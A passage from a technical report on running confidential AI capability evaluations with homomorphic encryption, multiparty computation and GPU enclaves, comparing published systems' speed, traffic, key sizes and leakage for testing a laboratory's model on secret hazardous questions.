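The laboratory never sees the institute's questions, so it cannot use them to set the ranges. Questions full of chemical names or genetic sequences may produce values outside those ranges, and the laboratory would not notice because the values are encrypted. The resulting errors would usually turn right answers into wrong ones, so a dangerous model could appear safe. A dishonest laboratory could also deliberately choose ranges that work for ordinary text and fail on hazardous subjects. A proof that it ran the agreed computation would not reveal this if the two sides had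 agreed to polynomials fitted to those ranges.

The institute could ask the laboratory to compare the original model with its polynomial version, both unencrypted, on public questions about similar subjects. It would need some assurance that the laboratory reported the results honestly, perhaps by having the neutral state watch. This seems more informative than measuring perplexity on Wikipedia text, because it would test the kind of input that matters for the score.

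### Secret lookup tables, larger models and longer questions

The benchmarked systems keep less secret than the laboratory wants. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public. In their system, the institute would look up its tokens in the model's embedding table before encrypting them, and the reported times exclude this step. Jayashankar and colleagues exclude model theft and servers that return false results from their threat model.

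The laboratory could keep the table secret by doing the lookup under encryption. For each token, the institute would encrypt a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's position, and the laboratory would multiply the encrypted list by the table. Llama-3-8B has about 128,000 possible tokens, so a 128-token question would fill about 500 ciphertexts instead of 16.

Model size is a more serious limitation. The largest model in the table has 8 billion weights, and leading models are probably much larger. If memory grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 400 billion would need about 49 terabytes even with Cerium's compression. It would also have more layers, so more steps would have to run one after another and errors would have more opportunities to build up.

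Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts. Under encryption, the laboratory cannot see which experts each token is sent to. It could run all of them and discard the unwanted results under encryption, but this would lose the computation that the design is meant to save. Researchers have worked on alternatives, such as CryptoMoE, which *ROSETTA* (2026) cites, but none of the systems in the table ran a mixture of experts.

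Running time and data size also grow faster than the length of the question. Attention compares every token with every other, so its work grows with the square of the input length. AEGIS takes 544 seconds for 512 tokens and 5,036 seconds for 2,048, which is about nine times as long for four times the text. Its encrypted intermediate values grow from 0.67 GB at 128 tokens to 53 GB at 2,048. In a survey of FHE-only systems by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *FESC*, all the systems with a stated input length except AEGIS stop at 128 tokens.

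*FESC* avoids the problem by replacing attention with a component whose computation grows linearly with input length. It combines FHE with MPC and processes 2,048 tokens in 77 minutes on one A100, slightly faster than AEGIS on four. But it only works on models designed with that component, so the institute could not use it to test an ordinary transformer.

Encrypting only part of the input is more practical for some tests. The institute could leave general instructions and background material unencrypted and encrypt only the hazardous question at the end. This would suit a short question about a published article, but it would not work if the background material showed which weapon or method the institute was asking about.

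### Dedicated chips

A chip designed for FHE could be faster than a graphics processor because it can devote its circuits to the operations that ciphertexts need most. Jayashankar and colleagues compared Cerium on eight B200s with three such designs. Cerium roughly matched CraterLake, was 2.3 times slower than ARK and was 4.4 times slower than an eight-chip version of Cinnamon. They measured Cerium on real hardware, but the figures for the other three come from simulations.

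Simulated times depend on assumptions about clock speeds, memory and connections between chips that may turn out to be wrong when the chips are made. Outsiders may also be unable to check these times. Gong and colleagues could test only Cinnamon's way of dividing work, which they ran on graphics processors, because Cinnamon's implementation is unpublished and relies on special hardware. Jayashankar and colleagues write that these chip designs need advanced manufacturing and are currently impractical to produce widely.

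The institute would not need to trust the manufacturer of a dedicated chip, because the chip would handle the questions only in encrypted form. The laboratory would still need to trust the chip with its unencrypted weights.

Even with the simulated gains, encrypted inference would still be much slower than normal inference. If Cinnamon's average advantage also applied to Llama-3-8B, Cerium's time would fall from 43 seconds to about 10. One B200 does the same work without encryption in about 0.02 seconds.

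## Measured cost of multiparty computation on language models

*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) ran LLaMA-7B, Meta's model with 7 billion weights, under multiparty computation, to their knowledge for the first time. Its three servers took about 200 seconds to read 8 tokens and produce one. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) processed 64 tokens with the same model in 8.9 seconds on two graphics processors. But that time excludes preparation that someone has to do before every run, and the two processors were in the same country. Both systems also assume that everyone follows the protocol.

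### Multiplying on shares

The earlier example multiplied a weight of 17 by an input of 3 modulo 100, using the prepared random numbers a = 40, b = 8 and c = 20. Cryptographers call such a set a triple. Once the parties have revealed the differences d = 77 and e = 95, each works only with its own shares:

| | Laboratory | Institute | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a | 15 | 25 | 40 |
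| Share of b | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Share of c | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| d × share of b | 31 | 85 | 16 |
| e × share of a | 25 | 75 | 0 |
| d × e, which only one party adds | 15 | – | 15 |
| Share of the product (sum of the last four rows) | 41 | 10 | 51 |

The parties need a fresh triple for every new pair of secrets. If they used the same a for a second weight of 20, they would reveal a difference of 80, and both would know that the two weights differ by 3.

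A triple can also consist of whole matrices, which is why linear layers need little traffic. One typical step in BERT-Base multiplies a 128 × 768 input matrix by a 768 × 768 weight matrix, which takes about 75 million multiplications. With a separate triple for each multiplication and 8 bytes per number, each party would send about 1.2 GB. With a matrix triple, each party sends only its shares of the masked input, which are 98,304 numbers or about 0.8 MB. The parties also have to reveal the masked weights, but they can do this once for all questions because the weights stay the same.

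A protocol with three servers can avoid triples. Dong and colleagues split each secret into three pieces and give each server a different pair of them. To multiply, each server combines the pieces it holds and sends one message. This is fast, but any two servers together hold all three pieces and could recover the secret.

In *BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), two parties multiply matrices with homomorphic encryption and use oblivious transfer for comparisons, without a third server or triples prepared by an outsider. This method took 0.51 seconds and 5 MB for the BERT-Base step above, whereas an older method based on oblivious transfer took 160 seconds and 18 GB.

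### Why softmax and activations take longer

A party can't tell from its own share whether a secret number is above 50. To compare two secret numbers, the parties have to work on them almost bit by bit, which takes many rounds of messages or a lot of traffic.

Activation functions need secret comparisons. BERT uses GeLU, which is close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large ones. Dong and colleagues approximate GeLU as 0 for inputs below −4, the input itself above 3, and two polynomials in between. The servers make three secret comparisons, compute both polynomials and use secret bits to select the right result, so no server learns which case applied.

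Softmax takes more steps:

1. The servers find the largest score. In a knockout tournament, 128 scores need seven comparisons in a row.
2. They subtract the largest score from all the others, so that no score is positive.
3. They approximate eˣ by (1 + x/32)³², which takes five squarings in a row. For x = −1 this gives 0.362, and the true value is 0.368. Below −14 they return 0.
4. They add up the results, compute one reciprocal and multiply every result by it.

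These comparisons also avoid the out-of-range errors that CKKS can produce, because the servers secretly detect when a value is out of range and switch to the right formula. Questions full of chemical names should therefore be less likely to distort the score. In tests by Dong and colleagues, LLaMA-7B produced exactly the same tokens as it did without encryption.

Even linear layers need some of this work, because MPC systems store decimals as whole numbers. With one decimal place, 1.2 × 0.3 becomes 12 × 3 = 36, and the parties have to drop the last digit to get 3, or 0.3. Suppose their shares of 36 are 58 and 78, modulo 100. If each party drops its own last digit, they get 5 + 7 = 12 instead of 3, because the original shares added up to more than 100. The parties need a secret comparison to correct this. Gupta and colleagues (2024) warn that CrypTen, a popular framework, lets each party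 drop digits on its own and therefore doesn't meet the standard definition of two-party security.

Lu and colleagues needed 0.40 GB and about 4 seconds for a million GeLUs. One layer of BERT-Base needs 393,216 GeLUs for 128 tokens, which take roughly 150 MB, compared with 5 MB for the matrix product above. *SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) cites a finding that nonlinear steps take over 77% of the time. *SecDTD* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the last three matrix products in each layer take 73% of the time in an ordinary run of BERT-Base but only 34% in a secure one.

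### Function secret sharing

Function secret sharing reduces the number of messages by moving most of the work on a nonlinear step into a preprocessing phase, before the parties know their inputs. It splits a function into two keys, one for each party. Each key hides part of the function, but when both parties apply their keys to the same number, their results are shares of the function's value at that number.

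Suppose the parties want to set negative numbers to zero. They work modulo 10, where 5 to 9 stand for −5 to −1. In the preprocessing phase, a dealer picks a secret mask, 4, and gives each party a share of it. The dealer also gives each party one row of random-looking digits:

| Masked number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's row | 3 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
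| Institute's row | 7 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Sum modulo 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

If the secret number is 3, the parties add their shares of the mask to their shares of the secret and reveal the masked total, 7. The laboratory looks up 8 and the institute looks up 5, which are shares of 3, the right answer. If the secret is −2, stored as 8, the masked total is 2. The parties look up 6 and 4, which are shares of 0. In both cases they exchange only one set of messages, and a party that doesn't know the mask learns nothing from the masked total.

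A full table for 64-bit numbers would be far too large, so real systems use short keys that produce the entries for certain simple functions, such as comparisons. In *FuseFSS*, the parties use one set of keys to compare the masked number with several thresholds, and another to get shares of the polynomial coefficients for the interval containing the secret. They then evaluate that polynomial using triples.

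*SIGMA* was the first system to run complete transformers this way. It ran Llama 2 with 13 billion weights in 44 seconds. Ma and colleagues replaced SIGMA's nonlinear steps with their own, which made it 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast on BERT and GPT models.

### Who would prepare the keys

Ma and colleagues assume that a dealer prepares the keys and triples. They don't specify who, and a suitable dealer is hard to find when the parties are rivals. A dealer that knows the mask is 4 and sees the masked number 7 can work out that the secret is 3. Both parties see the masked numbers, so either could read the other's secrets with the dealer's help.

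A dishonest dealer could also change the score. If it sets c to 21 instead of 20 in the triple above, the product becomes 52 instead of 51. The parties could ask for spare triples and open a random selection to check them, but this would probably miss a single false triple.

Lu (2025), in a presentation of *BumbleBee*, lists a "trusted first party" as an alternative to a trusted third party. This would not work here, because a laboratory that dealt the keys would know every mask and could read the questions.

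A neutral state could be the dealer. It would not need to take part in the test, so it could prepare the keys weeks earlier, deliver them on disks and destroy its copies. But the rivals could not verify that it had destroyed them, so they would have to assume that it would not collude with either of them, as they would with a third server. Trusted hardware could replace the neutral state, as in the design of Xue and colleagues.

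The laboratory and the institute could also generate the keys together, but this would take much longer than the times Ma and colleagues report. *BumbleBee* gives a rough idea of how fast two parties can run a model without a dealer. It takes about 8 minutes per token for LLaMA-7B on ordinary processors.

### Times from one machine room

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) warns that some published times cover only the online phase, some only the preprocessing, and some both. Traffic figures vary in the same way. For SIGMA on BERT-Base, Lu and colleagues give 34.4 GB, while Ma and colleagues give 1.06 GB per party. The figure from Ma and colleagues leaves out the keys, which probably account for most of the difference.

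All the systems in this table are secure only against semi-honest parties. A dash means that the source gives no figure or that the system has no separate preprocessing phase.

| System | Parties | Model and input | Network | Traffic during the run | Time for the run | Preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | 3 | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | 5 Gbit/s, 1 ms round trip | 10.8 GB | 33.9 s | – |
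| PUMA | 3 | LLaMA-7B, 8 tokens | 0.1 ms round trip | 1.8 GB | 200 s | – |
| BumbleBee | 2 | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | – | 6.4 GB | 290 s, as run by Ma and colleagues | – |
| BumbleBee | 2 | LLaMA-7B | – | – | About 8 min per token | – |
| SIGMA | 2 and a dealer | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | Local | 1.06 GB per party | 1.61 s | 1.32 s, 18.1 GB of keys |
| FuseFSS | 2 and a dealer | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | Local | 0.89 GB per party | 1.15 s | 1.08 s, 13.7 GB of keys |
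| SIGMA | 2 and a dealer | LLaMA-7B, 64 tokens | Local | – | 10.9 s | 6.4 s, 146 GB of keys |
| FuseFSS | 2 and a dealer | LLaMA-7B, 64 tokens | Local | – | 8.9 s | 5.1 s, 134 GB of keys |
| FuseFSS | 2 and a dealer | LLaMA-3.1-8B, 64 tokens | Local | – | 10.6 s | 6.6 s, 160 GB of keys |

PUMA and BumbleBee ran on ordinary processors, while SIGMA and FuseFSS ran on the same pair of graphics processors, one for each party. The table therefore can't show how much of FuseFSS's lead over PUMA comes from better cryptography. The comparison between FuseFSS and SIGMA is fair, and FuseFSS's gain on LLaMA-7B is only 22%.

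Ma and colleagues also treat the model's weights as public unless they state otherwise. They write that their method works with secret weights too, but the laboratory would need to confirm that the published times apply in that case.

For LLaMA-7B, FuseFSS needs 69 GB of keys for 16 tokens and 134 GB for 64, and the parties must discard the keys after one run. A dealer can generate 134 GB of keys in 5 seconds, but sending them over a 1 gigabit per second connection takes about 18 minutes. Unless the neutral state ships the keys in advance, the parties could therefore wait far longer for them than the run itself takes.

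### Two servers in different countries

Distance slows MPC because many messages can't leave until the previous ones arrive. Ma and colleagues project the time for a slower network as

time = computation + 2 × traffic per party / bandwidth + rounds × round-trip delay.

The paper doesn't give the number of rounds, but its projected times imply about 1,116 for BERT-Base, which has 12 layers, and about 2,230 for BERT-Large, which has 24. That is about 93 rounds per layer for both models.

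Their slowest network has a round-trip delay of 4 ms. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 km per second, so it can make the round trip in that time only if the two places are at most 400 km apart. If 10,000 km of cable connect the laboratory and the institute, the round-trip delay is at least 100 ms. The last row of this table applies the formula to that distance, with a bandwidth of 1 gigabit per second. All the rows are projections for FuseFSS running BERT-Base on 128 tokens.

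| Network | Computation | Sending data | Waiting for messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s, 0.5 ms | 1.0 s | 1.8 s | 0.6 s | 3.4 s |
| 400 MB/s, 4 ms | 1.0 s | 4.5 s | 4.5 s | 9.9 s |
| 125 MB/s, 100 ms | 1.0 s | 14.3 s | 111.6 s | 127 s |

The run takes 1.15 seconds when the machines are in one room and about 110 times as long, roughly two minutes, when they are in distant countries. Faster chips would hardly shorten the long-distance run, because computation takes up only one second of it.

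LLaMA-7B has 32 layers. If each also needs about 93 rounds, a forward pass takes nearly 3,000 rounds, and the parties spend about 5 minutes waiting for messages. At this distance, FHE can be faster for a single short question, because the institute only sends its encrypted question and waits for the encrypted answer. TurboFHE took 94.5 seconds to run a slightly larger model on 128 tokens.

Lu and colleagues timed individual steps on two networks, one with a speed of 1 gigabit per second and a delay of 0.5 ms, the other with 400 megabits per second and 4 ms. On the slower network, the matrix product took 0.52 seconds instead of 0.51, but a million GeLUs took 8.82 seconds instead of 3.95. Cai and colleagues report that whole runs of BERT-Base with older two-party systems took over 1,000 seconds on a wide-area network.

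The parties can spread the waiting time over many questions by running them together. With 100 multiple-choice questions, each message can carry the numbers for all of them, so the parties still need only about 3,000 rounds, but the traffic and the keys grow a hundredfold. Running questions together doesn't speed up a long written answer, because the model must finish each token before it can start the next, and every token takes another 5 minutes.

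The rivals could instead put their servers side by side in a neutral country. This would remove nearly all the delay, and each side could guard its own machine. But anyone who seized both machines could combine the shares and read both secrets, so the two governments would have to trust the building's security as well as the protocol.

### What malicious security adds

A rival could change the score in any of the systems in the table by departing from the protocol. Other systems are maliciously secure, meaning that they guard against such departures. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-party framework of this kind for large transformers, and SHARK (2025) uses function secret sharing. Dividing the running time of either system by that of FuseFSS would not show how much time malicious security adds, because the systems also differ in their parties, hardware or protocols.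 A fair test would run the same model on the same network with and without the checks for departures.

Xue and colleagues estimated the closest figure, a factor of 2.5 to 3.5, using a performance model rather than a timed run of a language model. Part of the overhead comes from attaching three tags to every number, which increases a triple from 3 shared numbers to 12 and requires the parties to compute new tags for every product.

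If the same factor applied to FuseFSS, a forward pass of LLaMA-7B on 64 tokens would take 22 to 31 seconds instead of 8.9. Semi-honest keys already take up 134 GB, and if tags make them several times larger, moving them in and out of memory could slow the run further. The two governments should measure the slowdown on a model as large as the one they want to test.

The extra time for malicious security would probably matter much less over a long distance. The parties can check many tags at once, so the checks need not add many rounds. With a 100 ms delay, the LLaMA-7B run would take a little over 5 minutes with semi-honest security and about 5 and a half minutes with malicious security, not counting the time to send the data.

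## What a complete evaluation would cost under each approach

Answering a multiple-choice question takes one forward pass, but writing a 500-token answer takes about 500, one after another. Tests of hazardous capabilities may need written answers, because a model that can pick the right step of a procedure from a list may not be able to write out the whole procedure. Homomorphic encryption takes roughly 100 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion weights, so 1,000 such answers would take one machine more than a year and a half, while an enclave can produce them in about a minute.

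### Generating text with a cache

A model writes an answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text and running again. In each layer, attention uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These don't change as the text grows, so ordinary software stores them in a key-value (KV) cache and processes only the newest token at each step.

If the model writes 500 tokens in reply to a 64-token question, the cache reduces the number of tokens it has to process from 156,750 to 563. Without the cache, the model has to process the whole sequence at every step, which means 64 tokens for the first step, 65 for the second and so on.

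The saving is smaller under encryption. A long question fills its ciphertexts, but the 4,096 numbers for a single new token of Llama-3-8B fill only an eighth of one. An operation takes as long on a nearly empty ciphertext as on a full one. The cache also grows at every step, but systems such as THOR and MOAI arrange their slots for a text of fixed length.

*Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) fills the empty slots with copies of the new token's numbers. It staggers the copies so that each lines up with a different part of the weight matrix, which lets one multiplication replace eight. For one matrix of Llama-3-8B, this takes 52 rotations instead of 375.

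They also leave gaps in the cache for later tokens. Suppose a ciphertext has four slots and each key has two numbers. The laboratory stores the first key, (3, 5), as (3, 0, 5, 0). The next key, (2, 7), comes out of the previous step as (0, 2, 0, 7), so the laboratory only has to add the two ciphertexts to get (3, 2, 5, 7). To compare both keys with the query (1, 4), it copies the query into (1, 1, 4, 4) and multiplies slot by slot, which gives (3, 2, 20, 28). It then adds a copy of this result rotated by two places, which puts the scores for the two keys, 23 and 30, in the first two slots. In the real system, one ciphertext holds the keys of eight tokens. The values need a different arrangement that spreads each token's values over many ciphertexts.

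Yu and colleagues used a server with an Intel Xeon Platinum 8558P CPU and one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. With a 64-token question and a total length of 512 tokens, Llama-3-8B takes 1.61 minutes per token on the GPU. On the CPU alone, it would take more than four hours.

The Cachemir paper reports that its system is 48.83 times as fast as MOAI and 67.16 times as fast as THOR on a CPU. It estimates the times for MOAI and THOR by multiplying the number of operations each would need by the average time per operation, rather than by timing complete runs. Most of the speedup comes from having a cache, since a simple cache with no other improvements already gives factors of 28 and 39.

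The 1.61 minutes is also a sum of separately timed parts. It equals 32 times the 3.02 seconds for one layer, so it seems to leave out computing the final scores and choosing the next token. It may also leave out the time to move the converted weights onto the A100, since they fill hundreds of gigabytes, far more than the chip can hold.

For short texts, Cachemir is no faster than the best software without a cache. TurboFHE processes 128 tokens from scratch in 94.5 seconds on one H100, a newer chip than Cachemir used, so a laboratory could rerun it for every new token. At 512 tokens, each rerun would probably take at least four times as long. Cachemir spends 1.78 of its 3.02 seconds per layer on bootstrapping, so faster encrypted arithmetic would probably speed it up too.

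### Choosing the next token

After the last layer, the laboratory holds encrypted scores for about 128,000 possible tokens. It can't see which is highest, but it needs the chosen token as input for the next step.

One solution is to find the highest score under encryption. A knockout tournament among 128,000 scores has 17 rounds of comparisons, and CKKS needs a high-degree polynomial for each round. The polynomials are also inaccurate when two scores are close. For scores of 5.01 and 5.00, the result might be 0.52 and 0.48 instead of 1 and 0. The model's next input would then be a blend of two tokens, which could change the rest of the answer.

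The institute could instead decrypt the scores, choose the token and send it back encrypted. This would add perhaps a tenth of a second to a step that takes 100 seconds. But the institute would see 128,000 scores for each token, or 64 billion over 500,000 tokens, and such scores can help an attacker extract the model's weights. The institute would also risk exposing its key through a reaction attack, since the laboratory would get 500,000 responses to study.

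Combining FHE with MPC seems better. The two parties could convert the encrypted scores into shares and use MPC to find the highest. MPC comparisons are exact, and neither party would see the scores or learn the chosen token. Zhu and colleagues' FESC system already converts between FHE and shares within each layer. The parties would have to exchange messages for every token, but the wait would still be short compared with 100 seconds.

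In many tests, each token is chosen at random in proportion to its probability. The parties can do this by adding suitable random numbers to the tokens' scores and choosing the token with the highest total. They should generate those numbers jointly, because a laboratory that chose them alone could steer the answers.

### What the length of an answer reveals

A model normally stops when it produces a special end token. If the run then stops too, the laboratory learns how long the answer was. In the security proof for FESC, text lengths, message sizes and timing are public. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* found that some researchers model such leaks formally, some exclude them and some do not mention them.

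The laboratory could learn a lot from the lengths because it knows its own model. Suppose the model refuses dangerous requests in about 20 tokens and answers harmless ones in about 300. The laboratory could then tell which encrypted questions the model refused. If it suspects that the institute asked a particular 41-token question, it could also put that question to the unencrypted model and check whether the answer has the same length as the encrypted one. This check is less reliable if the model chooses tokens randomly, but the length of the question would still be a clue.

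To prevent this, the institute can pad every question to the same length and have the model write the same number of tokens each time. The institute then ignores everything after the end token. If answers average 200 tokens and the limit is 500, the test takes 2.5 times as long. Rounding lengths up to a few fixed sizes, such as 100 and 500 tokens, would take less time but reveal a little more.

Enclaves have the same problem, because the host can measure how long each run takes and how much data leaves the machine. But padding an answer to 500 tokens takes an enclave only a few seconds.

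### Enclaves on graphics processors

Measurements of how much enclaves slow down language models vary widely. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports an overhead below 7% for most questions and close to zero for the largest model tested. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports results from one H100 in Google's cloud that amount to losses of 15.0% and 17.5% relative to normal speed. The paper gives these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the speed of the confidential run.

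Much of the variation seems to come from software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared confidential and ordinary runs on the same machine. The main processor sends the graphics processor a stream of small commands, and each takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One widely used program sends about 185 commands per step, which adds 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay.

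Another program normally copies each finished token back to the main processor while the next step runs. Confidential mode makes the graphics processor wait for the copy to finish, which cuts speed by 34 to 39%, but a software patch fixes this. When several chips share a model, they also have to encrypt the data they send each other, and no patch removes that overhead.

NVIDIA tested a model with 397 billion weights on its own B300 chips. The table shows how much slower the model ran than in an ordinary run.

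| Source | Chips | Model | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 3.6% for 2,048-token answers |
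| NVIDIA | B300s | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |

NVIDIA sells these chips, and Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, so both may have an interest in low figures. But the difference between 2% and 39% hardly matters for a test that takes minutes. None of these measurements shows whether the isolation holds against an attacker. Wang and colleagues also ran their tests with Secure Boot, a security feature, switched off.

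Starting an enclave also takes time. Asad and Grunseid did not measure startup or attestation, but they found that data can move onto the chip at 3.5 GB per second instead of 51.6. At that rate, 400 GB of weights would take about two minutes to load.

### The time for 1,000 written answers

Suppose the institute has 1,000 questions and the model writes 500 tokens for each, or 500,000 in total. The table's assumed time per token is 100 seconds for FHE, which is close to Cachemir's time, and 300 seconds for MPC, which is roughly the delay from sending messages between distant countries that LLaMA-7B would incur. The enclave figures are for Qwen3-8B on one B200 with unpatched software, which generates 6,805 tokens per second when producing 64 answers at a time.

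| | FHE | MPC between distant countries | Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 tokens on one system | 579 days | 4.8 years, one question at a time | 73 seconds |
| 500,000 tokens on 1,000 systems | 14 hours | 42 hours | Not needed |
| One answer of 32,000 tokens | 37 days | 111 days | About 4 minutes |

Without an enclave, the same B200 would need 45 seconds for the whole test.

With 1,000 systems, the FHE test seems affordable for a state. It takes about 13,900 hours of chip time, which would cost about $28,000 at an assumed $2 per hour. The cost would double if a neutral state repeated the computation to check it. Grading under encryption as well would add little, because a second model of similar size could read each 500-token answer in roughly six minutes at TurboFHE's speed, compared with the 14 hours it takes to write one.

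Adding machines does not speed up a single long answer, and many models now reason at length before they answer and could write 32,000 tokens for one hard question. The estimate of 37 days is probably too low, since attention takes longer as the text grows. The encrypted cache also grows with the text. Yu and colleagues report about 17 GB for 1,024 tokens, so 32,000 tokens would need about 530 GB.

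In MPC, running all 1,000 questions together on one pair of servers would cut the waiting from 4.8 years to 42 hours but would not reduce the amount of data sent. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* gives PUMA's traffic as 2.1 GB per token, or about a million gigabytes for the whole test. Sending this over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection would take 97 days. The two governments would need a much faster connection or servers in the same building.

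The institute can also ask fewer questions. If the model gets half of them right, the standard error of the score is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 5 points with 100. A 100-question test would therefore cost a tenth as much and still distinguish a model that scores 30% from one that scores 70%.

### Larger models

Most of the measurements so far are for models with 7 or 8 billion weights. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* estimates how long four existing systems would take with larger models. It fits a curve to the measurements if a system's paper reports several model sizes, and otherwise scales up a single measurement. The last row of the table is a separate estimate that assumes Cachemir's time grows in proportion to the number of weights.

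| System | Time per token, published | 70 billion weights, projected | 405 billion weights, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA (two parties and a dealer), without preparing keys | 23–38 s | 2 min | 6 min |
| PUMA (three servers) | 164 s | 27 min | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee (two parties) | 14 min | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| NEXUS (FHE), average over 32 questions run together | 52 s | 8 min | 44 min |
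| NEXUS, one question | 28 min | 4 hours | 23 hours |
| Cachemir (FHE) | 97 s | 14 min | 1.4 hours |

SIGMA's run time excludes the time spent on keys, which is the only reason it looks fast. For a model with 70 billion weights, each run would need about 1.4 terabytes of keys. Sending them over a fast local network would take about 20 minutes, ten times as long as the run itself.

At 1.4 hours per token, 1,000 Cachemir systems would take about four weeks to generate 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each, and one answer of 32,000 tokens would take about five years. These estimates assume that the time per token grows in proportion to the number of weights. If it grew with the number of weights to the power of 0.8, a token would take 37 minutes, and with a power of 1.2 it would take three hours. A mixture-of-experts model might be even slower if the laboratory had to run every expert for each token.

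Enclaves don't have this problem. Asad and Grunseid measured 2,449 tokens per second for MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, on eight B200s with 32 questions running at once. At that speed, the 500,000 tokens would take less than three and a half minutes.

### Why published times are hard to compare

Each paper measured something different, so the table above does not show which system is best. For example, BumbleBee's 14 minutes per token is nearly twice the 8 minutes that the same team reports elsewhere.

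The same study examined how common this problem is. Its authors recorded the conditions behind the results for 62 systems and compared every possible pair, 1,891 in all. They called two results directly comparable only if the papers matched on eight points:

- what the system keeps secret
- whom the parties have to trust
- the kind of model and task
- how far the system changes or approximates the model
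- which phases the time includes
- whether the time is an average over many questions
- the network
- whether the paper reports enough detail

Only 395 pairs had a similar kind of model and task, and only one pair matched on everything. In that pair, the designers of one system had rebuilt the other, yet the two papers still differ on whether to count preparation on the user's side in the total time.

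This standard is strict because a missing detail counts against a pair. But missing details ruled out only 55 of the 395 pairs, while real differences ruled out 339. Across all the pairs, the most common conflict was over trust. In 1,422 of them, the two systems differed in the number of parties or the kind of cheating they guard against. Only 4 of the 62 systems protect against malicious parties, so rivals have very little evidence about the kind of security they need.

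The study found that better cryptography helped make newer systems faster in 49 of the 62 papers but was never the only cause. Other causes included simpler models, faster chips and different ways of counting time. The two governments should therefore run their own tests of the candidate systems rather than choose one by its published speed. Each test should use the same model, questions, network and security requirements, and count all the preparation.

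### Tools and conversations

Some dangerous capabilities appear only when a model can act. A test might let it search a database, run code, read the error message and try again. The tools it uses can't read its commands while they are encrypted. In principle, FHE can run the tools under encryption too, but this seems hopeless for a web browser or an ordinary computer.

The parties therefore have to decrypt each command, run the tool and encrypt the result. The institute can do this on its own computers to keep its tools secret, since they may reveal as much about the test as its questions do. The laboratory would still see how many steps each task took, how long the institute spent on each step and how much text it sent back, unless the institute padded all three.

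Conversations have the same difficulty. To follow up on a vague answer, the institute has to read it before writing the next question. A second language model could ask the questions under encryption, but it would need its own encrypted run.

These intermediate decryptions would break an agreement to release only a score. Under a shared key, the laboratory would also have to approve each one, and it could stop the test whenever the model seemed to be answering badly. The governments would have to agree in advance on how many steps the institute may decrypt and what it may keep.

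Suppose a task takes 50 steps and the model writes 200 tokens at each. Writing those 10,000 tokens would take nearly 12 days at 100 seconds per token. If a tool returns 500 tokens at each step, reading the results would add at least another five hours at TurboFHE's speed. The steps have to run in order, so more machines would let the institute run more tasks at once but would not shorten any of them.

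An enclave can decrypt the commands internally and run many tools in the same sealed environment. Tools that need the internet are a problem because the program is supposed to release only the score, and a search query could leak part of a question or even a few of the model's weights. It would be safer to load a fixed collection of documents into the enclave before the test.

### Tests that are already practical

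FHE can already run tests that need only one forward pass per question. The institute can also avoid some generation by writing a complete answer itself and measuring the probability the model assigns to it, because one forward pass gives the probability of every token in a text. The table shows how long 1,000 items would take at each system's measured speed.

| Test | Time per item | One system | 100 systems |
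|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions of 128 tokens, Llama-3-8B with TurboFHE on one H100 | 94.5 s | 26 hours | 16 min |
| Answers of 10 tokens, Llama-3-8B at 100 seconds per token | 17 min | 12 days | 2.8 hours |
| Short texts for a classifier, BERT-Base with TurboFHE on one A100 | 25 s | 7 hours | 4 min |
| Documents of 2,048 tokens, a small Mamba model with FESC on one A100 | 77 min | 54 days | 13 hours |

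MPC can run some of these tests faster if the servers are close together. FuseFSS takes about 14 seconds, including preparation, for a 64-token question to LLaMA-7B, so 1,000 questions would take about four hours. The dealer would have to deliver about 134 terabytes of keys.

The most practical use may be testing small classifiers. Many developers use one to screen requests before they reach the main model, and the institute could test whether the laboratory's filter recognises secret examples of dangerous requests. But this would test only the filter, and wouldn't show what the main model can do without it.

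Short answers suit questions about facts, such as the name of a compound or the temperature of a reaction. They are less suited to measuring how well a model plans or solves problems, especially if it normally reasons for thousands of tokens before answering. A high score on a short-answer test would still be a warning, but a low score would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

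## Attacks on enclaves and what a state could do with them

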